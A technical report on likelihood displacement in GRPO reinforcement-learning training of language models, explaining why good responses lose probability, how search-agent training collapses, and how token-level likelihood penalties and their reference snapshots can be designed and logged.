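# Token-level and response-level likelihood penalties for protecting good responses in policy-gradient training of language models

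## Why a good response can lose probability during training

Reinforcement learning is a standard stage in training a language model. After the model has learned to predict text, developers have it respond to prompts, then score the responses and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model is called a "policy" when viewed as a rule for producing the next piece of text, and policy-gradient methods adjust its parameters by following the gradient of the expected score.

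All responses come from the same parameters, so a training step that changes the probability of one response also changes the probability of others. As a result, a response that earned a good score can become less probable after the step. One remedy is a likelihood penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows when a good response loses probability. Engineers can apply the penalty to every token that became less likely, or only when the response as a whole did. The better choice depends on how the response loses probability.

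### Probabilities of tokens and of responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.36. For a response of several hundred tokens the product is tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This sum is the response's log-likelihood, which in the example is ln 0.9 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 = ln 0.36 ≈ −1.02.

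The drop in a text's log-probability is its value before an update minus its value after. A drop of 0.3 multiplies the text's probability by e^(−0.3), leaving about 74% of it. A response's drop is the sum of its tokens' drops, so a total of 0.3 can come from one token while the others stay the same, or from 100 tokens that each drop by 0.003, a change too small to notice when looking at single tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens drops by 0.01, the response's probability falls to less than 1/20,000 of its former value.

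### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one policy-gradient method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning and later used for its R1 model. For each prompt the current model writes a group of responses, known as rollouts. A checker gives each rollout a reward r, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then converts rewards into advantages:

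A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The advantage measures how many standard deviations a response's reward is above or below the group mean. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome.

Suppose two responses out of eight are right. Each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. So as the model gets better at a prompt, training pushes harder against each remaining wrong response. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero.

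Training compares the model with the old policy, the earlier snapshot that wrote the rollouts. For each token, let γ be its probability now divided by its probability under the old policy. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens in the group, of

min( γA, clip(γ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces γ by the nearer end of the range whenever γ falls outside it. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, there is nothing further to gain on a given batch from making a token of a right response more than 20% more likely, or a token of a wrong response more than 20% less likely.

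### Likelihood displacement

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, a NeurIPS paper, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that right responses often barely gain likelihood under this scheme. To isolate a single step, they sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question, they reset the model to its starting parameters, applied one GRPO update, and measured the average change in log-likelihood of the right responses. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, the log-likelihood fell on average for a significant share of the questions. With two small Qwen models, the typical failure was milder, with almost no gain. The researchers named the effect "lazy likelihood displacement". This report uses "likelihood displacement" to mean the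 fall, or failure to rise, of a good response's likelihood during training that should raise it.

A good response loses probability mostly because training also penalizes wrong responses. In an experiment that set all negative advantages to zero, so that only correct responses drove the update, the correct responses gained much more probability, several times more on some questions.

Before each token, the model turns the text so far into a vector of numbers, the hidden embedding, and similar texts tend to get similar vectors. An update made at one vector carries over to another in proportion to their inner product, so training on one response also affects others. The theorem in the mathematics paper adds up these effects over all pairs of tokens with one from the right response and one from a wrong response, then subtracts the corresponding effects from right responses. Each pair contributes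 the similarity of the two embeddings multiplied by the similarity of the two prediction errors, where a prediction error is the difference between the token that appeared and the probabilities the model had given to all tokens. The larger the total, the less probability the right response gains, and a large enough total makes it lose probability.

A right response can lose likelihood when the model gives low probability to the wrong responses in its group, and when the embeddings of those wrong responses closely resemble those of the right response. The first condition can have a large effect. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the same token follows the same text in a right and a wrong response. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the prediction-error factor is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it gives the token a probability of 0.1, the factor is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62,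 which is 81 times as large.

The same arithmetic explains why training on wrong responses can also help. Where a right and a wrong response first differ, the factor is negative, so lowering the wrong token's probability raises the right one's. Ignoring wrong responses loses this benefit. In full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the version that used only positive advantages averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 41.1% for ordinary GRPO.

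A good response that shares text with wrong responses loses probability only if the downward effect of the wrong responses outweighs the upward effect of the right ones. This can happen because the wrong responses are longer or less probable, or because more of them contain the shared wording. Otherwise the effects can cancel. For example, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so when all the responses share an opening, their direct effects on it cancel at the first update.

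The proof assumes freely adjustable embeddings and infinitely small steps, and it omits clipping, so it is only a guide to the mechanism. It still has some predictive value. Deng and colleagues ranked questions by the theorem's total and compared the top ten with the ten questions whose correct responses had gained the least likelihood. The two lists shared five questions for the DeepSeek model and six for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with about two expected from random ranking.

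*On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models that answer questions with a search engine. One question was who won the 2015 grand final of the NRL, the Australian rugby league. Two rollouts sent equivalent queries and got back the same article. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and was right. The other answered "North Queensland" and got no reward, so GRPO lowered the probability of all its tokens, including those in the good search query.

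Deng and colleagues present the pair as a case of similarity, but the other condition was probably at work as well. The failed rollout plans its search in odd English ("Bespoken search seem to be fitting solution here"), wording to which a healthy model gives little probability. The two rollouts differ more in their second example, about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. The right rollout is short and ends in "Sam-I-Am", while the wrong one contains a long stretch of nonsense before it names "the first-person narrator". Each of those improbable tokens adds to the downward push on the right rollout's probability.

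### The collapse of search agents

The effect looks like a modest inefficiency in single-step tests on mathematics, but it did much more damage in search agents. Search-R1, a training recipe that Bowen Jin and colleagues published in 2025, has the model reason, issue a query, receive retrieved passages, and repeat until it gives an answer. A turn is the stretch of tokens the model writes between two tool results. The retrieved passages stay in the context but do not count towards the loss. Training with GRPO in this setting had a reputation for failing suddenly, and Deng and colleagues reproduced the failure. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps, with reward falling to zero, on all four Qwen2.5 models they tried, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning.

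They trace the collapse through three phases. At first, the likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly flat while reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood drifted down, while reward grew slowly and the gradient's size stayed steady. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradient surged, and the run broke down. Judged by reward alone, the run would have looked healthy for most of that time.

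The researchers repeated the single-update test on this task with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several points in training. They used the first 50 training questions, excluding those whose responses were all correct or all wrong. At step 50, the correct responses to most questions lost a negligible amount of likelihood after one update. By step 140, one update substantially reduced the likelihood of the correct responses to over half of the questions.

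At least part of what had changed in between was the quality of the wrong responses. Deng and colleagues counted the first search of a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right response. By step 140, roughly 60% of wrong responses opened with a correct search. The likelihood of the first turn also fell faster than that of the second, and dropped below it around step 110, when about half of the wrong responses began correctly. This fits the theorem, because right and wrong responses are most alike in the first turn, so that is where raising the likelihood of right responses conflicts with lowering the likelihood of wrong ones.

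Deng and colleagues describe the acceleration as a spiral. As responses lose likelihood, the model spreads its probability over more tokens and samples stranger text. When this text appears in incorrect responses, it produces larger prediction errors, which reduce the likelihood of correct responses further at the next update. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, did rise faster and faster before the collapse, while response length and the number of valid searches stayed stable until late.

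The training curves bend at the same step, so they do not establish which change caused the other. The single-update test is stronger evidence because the model is reset for each question, so only the GRPO step can account for the change in likelihood. It shows that a response can lose likelihood from its own group's update, and that this became common late in training. However, the test covered at most 50 questions and one 3-billion-parameter model, and it does not by itself show that lost likelihood made the run fail.

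### Rival explanations

*SimpleTIR* (2025), a study of multi-turn training with tools, attributes the problem to low-probability tokens. Tool output is unlike what the model would write, and once it enters the context, the model's own text starts to contain low-probability stretches, which get worse with each turn. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio γ is 10. Clipping does not cap this ratio when the token belongs to a wrong response, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

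Deng and colleagues accept that large gradients from wrong responses cause the final collapse. They object that this doesn't explain how those responses became so unlikely, and that training starts to fail earlier. In one of their runs, reward and the likelihood of right responses had already dropped sharply when the gradient norm was still only about 2.

Another possible explanation is a mismatch between the software used for inference and training. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two can give different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. In the post *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four GRPO runs with tool use on Qwen3-14B-Base that all collapsed. Some of the runs used each batch for a single update, so stale rollouts could not have caused their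 collapse, and the usual fixes failed. The team concluded that the mismatch was the likely cause.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) strengthened that case considerably by removing the mismatch, using a rollout program whose probabilities equal the training program's bit for bit. In GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, the matched run held a training reward of about 0.93. With the ordinary inference program, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and ended near zero. The pattern was similar for a 30-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without ratios or clipping.

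The mismatch between the sampling and training programs can cause collapse even when it is small on average. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, often traced collapse to a few tokens in a sequence, or even one, with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and around 0.01 in the training program. The probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch also changes during training and that halving the learning rate at intervals limits it.

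The timing argument that Deng and colleagues use against exploding ratios cannot be used against mismatch, because reward also began to fall before the gradient spiked in the zero-mismatch study. In that study, over the first ten training steps on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage with mismatch and none did without it, which seems to rule out displacement. But the zero cannot be literally true for every token in a group with both right and wrong responses. When a right and a wrong response open with the same word, that word has one change in probability and two advantages of opposite sign. The comparison is good evidence that mismatch moves many tokens in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show much about step 140 of training a search agent, because displacement was still mild at step 50 in the search runs.

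Displacement is a real effect of GRPO updates, but whether it is the main cause of collapse remains open. Both problems may well occur in the same run. A useful first check on a collapsing run is to compare the log-probabilities that the two programs give to the same tokens, since a likelihood penalty does not remove their disagreement. Tracking the average drop cannot replace this check. In the zero-mismatch study, one common setup had an average drop close to the healthy run's for about 700 steps while its reward was already falling.

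### Why clipping does not restore lost likelihood

Clipping limits how far training will push a token, but it does this only by switching gradients off, so it does not prevent displacement. Going through the GRPO formula case by case, with ε = 0.2, shows this.

| Advantage of the response | Token's ratio γ below 0.8 | γ between 0.8 and 1.2 | γ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Push up, weight γ × A | Push up, weight γ × A | No gradient |
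| Negative | No gradient | Push down, weight γ × A | Push down, weight γ × A, no ceiling |
| Zero | No gradient | No gradient | No gradient |

If a token in a right response has an advantage of 1.73, the weight on raising its probability is 1.73 when that probability is at its old value. If spillover from other responses has cut the probability to 74% of that value, the weight falls to 1.28. The objective still pushes the probability up, but with less weight than before the drop, and no term pulls it back to its old value. The lower limit of the clip range doesn't counteract the drop because it applies only to tokens of wrong responses.

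A response with zero advantage has less protection. When all the rollouts for an easy question are correct, none of them gets any gradient, however far their likelihood has fallen. Updates from other prompts can lower their likelihood, and nothing in GRPO offsets the decrease.

The timing of updates further weakens clipping as a safeguard. Deng and colleagues collected batches of 512 and split them into mini-batches of 256, which makes two updates per batch. At the first update, every ratio equals 1, so clipping does nothing. If each response is used once, the ratio for a correct response from the first mini-batch is not computed again after the second update, so any probability the response lost in that update goes undetected.

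### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when a good response loses probability, other text gains it. Alignment researchers worry about which text gains. The best-known example, which predates the GRPO findings, is in *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to widen the likelihood gap between the preferred and the rejected one. Both can become less likely while the gap grows. In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to prefer the single-token response "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from as much as 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

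Refusals also became less likely during training meant only to teach models to refuse. Researchers took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and trained the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training on those requests lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

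Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar, as measured from their embeddings, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Razin and colleagues also note that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where the probability can move to equally good responses. The GRPO theorem extends theirs, so a similar loss of refusals under GRPO is plausible. This remains an inference from the shared mechanism, because the mathematics and search experiments scored only whether answers were correct.

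## Choosing which responses to protect and measuring what they lose

A likelihood penalty acts only on responses in its preserving set whose probability has fallen below its value in an earlier snapshot of the model. Engineers have to choose the set and the snapshot before they choose between penalizing tokens and penalizing whole responses. They also need to know when during training the probabilities can differ from their snapshot values, because in some common setups they never do.

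### Zero advantage includes wrong answers

Deng and colleagues protect every response with an advantage of zero or more. They call responses with a positive advantage "correct" and those with zero advantage "untrained", because GRPO gives zero-advantage responses no gradient. In the model card for their released checkpoint, they present this rule only as an example of a preserving set.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the responses in a zero-advantage group are either all right or all wrong. If they are all wrong, the penalty discourages any fall in the probability of wrong answers. A wrong response in a mixed group has a negative advantage and gets no protection, so the penalty protects a wrong answer only when every other sample for the same prompt is also wrong.

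How often this matters depends on the difficulty of the prompts. Deng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt. If each response is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the preserving set looks like this:

| Chance that a response is right | Wrong responses as a share of the set with advantage ≥ 0 | Right responses left out if the set requires advantage > 0 |
|---|---|---|
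| 10% | 86% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 62% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 41% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 66% |

Real datasets mix easy and hard prompts, which makes groups with all right or all wrong responses more common. If half the prompts have a 5% chance of a right response and half have a 95% chance, the average is 50%, but wrong responses make up 44% of the responses with zero or positive advantage. Requiring a positive advantage would exclude 77% of the right responses.

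Responses with zero advantage need the penalty most, because they get no policy gradient of their own. For example, if every response in a group refuses an unsafe request and earns full reward, all the advantages are zero, and a protected set limited to positive advantages omits the refusals. A set that also includes zero advantages protects them, but it also protects compliance when every response in a group complies with the request and earns no reward.

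There are still reasons to protect wrong responses in uniform groups. Early in training they may be most of what the model writes, and they often contain valid tool calls and sensible queries. Keeping them probable also slows the drift towards improbable text that makes later updates more damaging. But protecting them can slow learning. Suppose all five responses to a question search once and then answer wrongly. If training on other prompts teaches the model to search more than once, the old responses should become less likely, and the penalty opposes that change. One of the 3-billion-parameter models that Deng and colleagues trained with the penalty got stuck at one search per question. Uniformly wrong groups may have contributed, although protecting right answers found with a single search would have a similar effect.

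With right-or-wrong rewards, a simple alternative is to protect every response that earned a reward of 1, whatever its advantage. This still protects responses in groups where every response is right, but excludes groups where every response is wrong. This alternative has not been tested as the broader set has. The ablations in the first version of the paper vary the gate, the penalty weight and the treatment of answer tokens, but always use the broader set. The single-update test on search questions can't compare the two sets either, because it excluded all uniform groups.

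When rewards are graded, a response with a reward of 0.1 has a positive advantage if the others in its group got zero, while one with 0.9 has a negative advantage if the group averages 0.95. In both cases, a minimum reward is a better guide to quality than the sign of the advantage. Some recipes, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, discard groups before training if all their responses got the same reward. The rules "advantage of zero or more" and "advantage above zero" then select almost the same responses, and groups whose responses are all right get no protection under either.

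None of these rules protects a good turn inside a failed response. The model card refers to "non-negative-advantage actions", but GRPO gives every turn the advantage of its whole response. A good search query in a failed response is therefore left out of the protected set unless the whole group failed. Otherwise, it benefits only indirectly, when a correct response in the set contains similar text.

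### Old policy or fixed reference

Deng and colleagues measure drops in likelihood against the old policy, which they describe as the "previous step". The usual alternative is a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Many GRPO setups already include one to compute a KL term, which penalizes divergence between the current model's token probabilities and the reference's. Deng and colleagues trained with a KL weight of 0.001.

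The old policy is reset to the current model at each batch, so losses can accumulate. If a response loses 0.02 of log-likelihood per batch, each drop looks negligible. Over 60 batches, about the length of the slow decline in the search runs, the total is 1.2, and the response keeps only 30% of its original probability. The penalty opposes each loss while the model trains on that batch, but any loss that remains becomes part of the next batch's baseline.

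A fixed reference would register the whole 1.2, but it gives little protection to anything the model has learned since training began. Suppose the starting model gives a useful search query a probability of 0.05 and training raises it to 0.70. If a bad update then halves it to 0.35, the drop against the old policy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The drop against the starting model is about −1.95, so there is no penalty. The penalty would start only when the probability fell below 0.05, after the query had lost everything it gained in training. This is a serious weakness for search agents, which learn much of their searching during this training.

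A fixed reference can also hold back useful changes. Suppose the starting model answers a question from memory with probability 0.6, and training reduces this to 0.2 because searching is more reliable. When an answer from memory is right, it enters the preserving set with a drop of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the penalty pushes the model back towards answering from memory. The same response has a drop of zero when measured against the old policy at the start of training on the batch.

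Engineers could also measure drops in likelihood against a snapshot that changes more slowly than the old policy. Trust Region DPO, a version of Direct Preference Optimization, updates its reference model during training. The example configuration in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to methods in the company's training library TRL, updates the reference every 512 steps and moves it 60% of the way towards the current model. Using such a snapshot for a likelihood penalty would be experimental and would require another copy of the model's weights. GRPO already needs the old policy's log-probabilities for its ratios, so measuring drops against the old policy takes almost no extra computation.

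The old policy is the better default reference for the penalty, while a fixed snapshot is useful for monitoring. Neither snapshot can protect a response the model no longer produces. If a good query has become so rare that no rollout contains it, the drop in its likelihood can't be measured from the batch.

### When the drops can differ from zero

At the first update on a batch, the current model is identical to the old policy, so every drop is zero and so is the penalty. If training uses each batch for only one update, the penalty has no effect. Hugging Face similarly warns that GSPO, a GRPO variant with one probability ratio per response, changes nothing unless the trainer makes several updates per batch.

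When its input is exactly zero, PyTorch's relu function has a gradient of zero, but clamp with a minimum of zero passes the full gradient. If a token-level penalty uses clamp instead of relu, the first update raises the probability of every protected token, including those in uniformly wrong responses.

The search runs used batches of 512 and mini-batches of 256, so they made two updates per batch if both numbers count prompts. The table shows what the drops contain at each update for mini-batches A and B, assuming each contains complete groups. It also includes a second pass for comparison.

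| Update | Mini-batch | Updates that affect its drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, first pass | None, so every drop is zero |
| 2 | B, first pass | The update on A |
| 3 | A, second pass | The updates on A and B |
| 4 | B, second pass | Both updates on A and one on B |

In a single pass, half the responses never receive a penalty, and the likelihood drops in the other half are side effects of training on different prompts. The theorem and the single-update tests, however, concern damage to a correct response from wrong responses in its own group. For mini-batch B, that damage happens at update 2, after the penalty has been calculated, so a single-pass penalty cannot respond to it.

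The penalty still prevented collapse in the published runs. One possible reason is that responses to different prompts share a lot of wording. In the examples from a trained 7-billion-parameter model, a response about a film's screenwriter and another about the age of two universities both begin "To answer this question, I need to find out". Raising the probability of these words in one response raises it in the other. A single-pass penalty can only oppose the loss of likelihood that an update on one prompt causes in right responses to other prompts. The single-update test didn't measure this loss because it reset the model for each question.

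Alternatively, the runs may have made more than one pass. The paper doesn't give the number of passes, and the model card explains only how to run the trained model. Search-R1 builds on the open-source training library verl, whose Chinese-language configuration guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, gives one pass as the default.

Even the figure of two updates depends on the software version. In verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the batch size is the number of prompts, so 512 prompts with five samples each give 2,560 responses. If the mini-batch size of 256 refers to responses, there are ten updates. A copy of verl's worker code, *fsdp workers*, multiplies the mini-batch size by the number of samples per prompt, which gives 1,280 responses per mini-batch and therefore two updates.

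The phrase "previous step" is also ambiguous. It could mean the model that generated the batch or the model just before the latest update. The penalty formula uses the same symbol as the GRPO ratio, which favours the first reading. With two updates in one pass over the batch, both readings give the same drops at the second update. With ten updates, the drops in the last mini-batch would reflect nine updates on the first reading and one on the second. The same penalty weight can therefore multiply very different drops, so anyone reusing the published weight needs to know the number of updates per batch.

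### Tokens the model did not write

The drop in a response's likelihood should be calculated only over tokens that the model wrote, as the GRPO loss is. Deng and colleagues warn that training on retrieved passages may lead the model to memorize them. Including the passages can also distort the measurement. Suppose the log-likelihood of the model's own 100 tokens rose by 0.5 in total, while that of 500 retrieved tokens fell by 0.01 each. Counting all 600 tokens would give a drop of 4.5, even though the model's own text became more likely.

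The passages must remain in the context, however, because the model wrote its later turns after reading them. Both log-probabilities used to compute a drop should therefore be conditioned on the exact passages from the original rollout. Repeating the search could return different passages, and the drop would then reflect the change in input as well as any change in the model.

Some environment text is easy to mistake for the model's own. In the failed *Green Eggs and Ham* rollout, the model misformatted its tool call, and the environment inserted a note that begins "My previous action is invalid". Although the note is in the first person, the mask has to exclude it. The mask should also exclude padding, the filler that gives all sequences in a batch the same length.

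Deng and colleagues also tested excluding the final answer from the penalty, to encourage more searching. Engineers who do this should still log any drop in the answer's likelihood, or they won't notice if right answers become less likely.

### Logging drops before adding a penalty

An ordinary GRPO run already produces most of the necessary data. The policy-loss function in verl receives the old and current log-probabilities, the advantages and the response mask. Only the division into turns is missing, and in a search agent the gaps in the mask supply it. Engineers can therefore measure displacement before they decide whether to penalize it:

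1. After sampling, calculate each token's log-probability with the training program and save it with the mask, the reward and the prompt's identifier. Values from the sampling program would add the mismatch between the two programs to every drop.
2. At each update, subtract the current log-probability from the saved one and set masked positions to zero. Add up the results for each turn and for the whole response, and also record the mean per token, since long responses can have large totals.
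3. Keep separate averages for right responses in mixed groups, wrong responses in mixed groups, uniformly right groups and uniformly wrong groups. Separate them by update number as well, or the zeros from the first update will dilute the rest.
4. After the last update on a batch, score a sample of its responses once more without calculating gradients. On a single pass, this is the only measurement that includes the damage from a response's own group.
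5. Save a few hundred good responses early in training and score them every 10 or 20 batches. This shows slow losses, including losses in responses the model has stopped producing.

The first update is a useful test of the code because its drops should be zero except for small numerical noise. Large drops point to a fault. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists wrong masking and stale caches among the silent mistakes that are harder to find than mathematical errors. Either could produce drops that look like displacement.

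The sign also needs checking. Deng and colleagues define displacement as the new log-likelihood minus the old one, so a drop in likelihood is negative, but their penalty uses the old minus the new, which makes a drop positive.

Totals for whole responses can hide losses in individual turns. Suppose a response has two turns of three tokens each. The log-probability drops in the first turn are 0.20, 0.05 and −0.05, a total of 0.20, so the turn keeps 82% of its probability. The drops in the second turn are −0.30, 0.10 and −0.15, a total of −0.35. The total drop for the response is −0.15, so it became about 16% more likely, even though its first turn and half of its tokens became less likely.

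The first turn lost likelihood fastest in the search runs, so its curve is especially worth watching. Deng and colleagues also recommend watching entropy and sudden jumps in the probability ratios.

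## Penalising every token that became less likely

The simplest likelihood penalty treats each token separately. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, the revised version of their paper on search agents, define it as

L = (1 / N_P) × Σ max(0, drop)

The sum runs over every token the model wrote in the protected responses, and N_P is the number of those tokens. A token that became more likely counts as zero, so its gain can't offset another token's loss. Suppose a protected response has four tokens with drops of 0.30, −0.50, 0.10 and −0.20. The drops add up to −0.30, so the response became more likely, but the penalty is still (0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.10. Training adds λL to the GRPO loss, where λ is the penalty weight. Deng and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for most of their models.

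### The penalty as a bonus on the advantage

The old log-probability is a stored number, so only the current one has a gradient. If a token became less likely, the penalty pushes its current log-probability back up. The slope of max(0, drop) is 1 for any positive drop, so this push has the same weight however far the log-probability fell. Tokens that became more likely get no push from the penalty.

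This has the same effect as giving fallen tokens a larger advantage. Let N be the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole batch, and suppose GRPO averages over all of them. GRPO then pushes an unclipped token with weight γA / N, where γ is its current probability divided by its old one. The penalty adds λ / N_P for a fallen token in a protected response. Taking out the common factor 1 / N, the total weight is

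γA + λ × N / N_P

The second term is the bonus. In a group where half the responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 1. With λ = 0.2 and half the tokens protected, the bonus is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so a token whose probability has fallen slightly below its old value gets a weight of about 1.4 instead of 1. The table extends the example to larger falls.

| Token's ratio γ | GRPO alone, advantage 1 | With the penalty, advantage 1 | With the penalty, advantage 0 |
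|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

In correct responses, GRPO gives the weakest push to the tokens whose probability has fallen furthest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider this a flaw in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, because these tokens most need to recover. To test this, they replaced the ratio of each token in a correct response with the response's average ratio. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics this way, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy improved. The change raised the weight of tokens with below-average ratios and lowered the weight of those with above-average ratios, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more, but it gives some support to a bonus that doesn't shrink as a token becomes less likely.

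When a response has zero advantage, the penalty is almost the only term that affects it. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the penalty contributes 0.4 for a token at half its reference probability, while the KL term contributes 0.001.

Every token in a batch that became less likely gets the same bonus, so the bonus matters most in easy groups. If four of five responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.5, and a bonus of 0.4 nearly doubles it. If only one is right, its advantage is 2, and the same bonus increases it by only a fifth. The bonus also depends on how much of the batch is protected. With λ = 0.2, it is 1.0 when a fifth of the tokens are protected and 0.22 when nine-tenths are. Training programs often split a mini-batch into smaller pieces to save memory, and if the code calculates N_P separately for each piece, the bonus will differ between pieces. Dividing the penalty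 by N instead of N_P would keep the bonus at λ.

### Why unlikely tokens still move more

A constant bonus does not depend on the size of a drop. For the same total drop of 1.0, the penalty gives one bonus if a single token fell and 100 if the drop is spread over 100 tokens. This could be a weakness, because large drops in a few tokens can cause much of the damage. In preference training, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of likelihood displacement to outlier tokens whose likelihood falls sharply.

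The way a language model computes probabilities partly corrects for this. It computes them from scores called logits, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. With equal weights, a token with probability 0.1 therefore gets nine times as large a push on its logit as a token with probability 0.9. A token that fell from 0.60 to 0.22 gets 13 times the push of one that fell from 0.95 to 0.94.

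Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extend this result to the whole network in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They prove that the size of the gradient a token produces at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − π, provided no layer stretches or shrinks its input without limit. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, the measured gradients were roughly proportional to 1 − π.

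When Yang and colleagues updated only the tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated only those likely tokens. They also found that slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens in good responses became more likely in an ordinary GRPO step. A token-level penalty may therefore apply to a large share of a response's likely tokens, including many that became only trivially less likely. Its large updates to unlikely tokens could also shift the probabilities of likely ones again. Nobody has measured this with the penalty switched on.

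### The charge of over-constraint

Deng and colleagues object to the token-level penalty because a response can become more likely overall while a few of its tokens become less likely, and penalising those tokens may constrain training too much. They interpret the slightly lower scores from training with this penalty as a sign that it does. They prefer versions with a gate, which switches the penalty off when a whole response or turn has become more likely. They did not report how often the token-level penalty applied to responses that had become more likely overall.

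The argument is incomplete. Raising the probability of a token that became less likely in a correct response makes the whole response more likely, so the bonus does not directly make the response less likely. The harm must come from competition with other text for the same probability mass.

Such competition arises where two right responses share an opening and then branch. Suppose the next token is either "search" or "answer", each with a probability of about 0.5, so raising one must lower the other. Of ten responses, five take each branch. Three of the five that search are right, as are two of the five that answer, so each right response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. The advantages sum to 3 − 2 = 1 for "search" and 2 − 3 = −1 for "answer". The gap of 2 determines how fast probability moves towards "search".

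Once "answer" has become slightly less likely, its two right responses get a bonus of 0.4 each. Its total weight rises to −0.2, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, and the shift towards searching slows by 40%. If four of the searching responses and one of the answering responses had been right, the gap would have shrunk by only 7%, from 6 to 5.6. The penalty therefore slows the shift considerably when the preference is weak and only slightly when it is strong. With λ = 0.5, it would cancel the weaker preference completely.

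Whether this resistance is harmful depends on why the batch favours searching. If searching succeeded in three attempts out of five and answering in two out of five, the difference could easily be chance, and slowing the model's response to chance does no harm. But if searching really works 60% of the time and answering 40%, the penalty resists the change in batch after batch and slows learning. Learning can still continue, because the old policy is reset to the current one at each batch, so the penalty never pulls the model back to an earlier policy.

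When every response in a group is protected, the penalty discourages probability shifts in either direction. Suppose "search" has a probability of 0.6 and "answer" 0.4, and all ten responses are right, six with a search and four without. If the probabilities shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the log-probability of each of the four "answer" tokens drops by 0.29, and the average penalty over the ten tokens is 0.12. If they shift to 0.5 and 0.5, the log-probability of each of the six "search" tokens drops by 0.18, and the average is 0.11. Both averages are close to 0.1, the amount of probability that moved from one token to the other, which is called the total variation distance. For small changes in general, the penalty approximates this distance when averaged over everything the old policy might write.

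In such a group, both methods earn the same reward, so any shift between them comes from training on other prompts. Resisting that shift keeps the model able to use both correct methods.

GRPO alone tends to favour the method that is already gaining. Suppose half the responses in a group are right, and the probability of "search" has risen from 0.6 to 0.7 while that of "answer" has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. Right responses then reinforce "search" with a weight of 1.17 and "answer" with a weight of 0.75. The bonus raises the weight on "answer" to 1.15, making the two nearly equal. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests that this could preserve variety. In its experiments, strengthening unlikely tokens in right responses increased entropy, while strengthening likely ones reduced it faster.

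The penalty protects only methods that appear among the sampled responses. If each response has a 10% chance of using a rarer method, 59% of groups of five won't contain it. Deng and colleagues scored their models by exact match with the reference answer, which doesn't measure whether a model can still reach that answer in several ways. Over-constraint is therefore plausible when one correct method should replace another, but the case that it is a general problem is weak.

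### Comparison with a KL penalty

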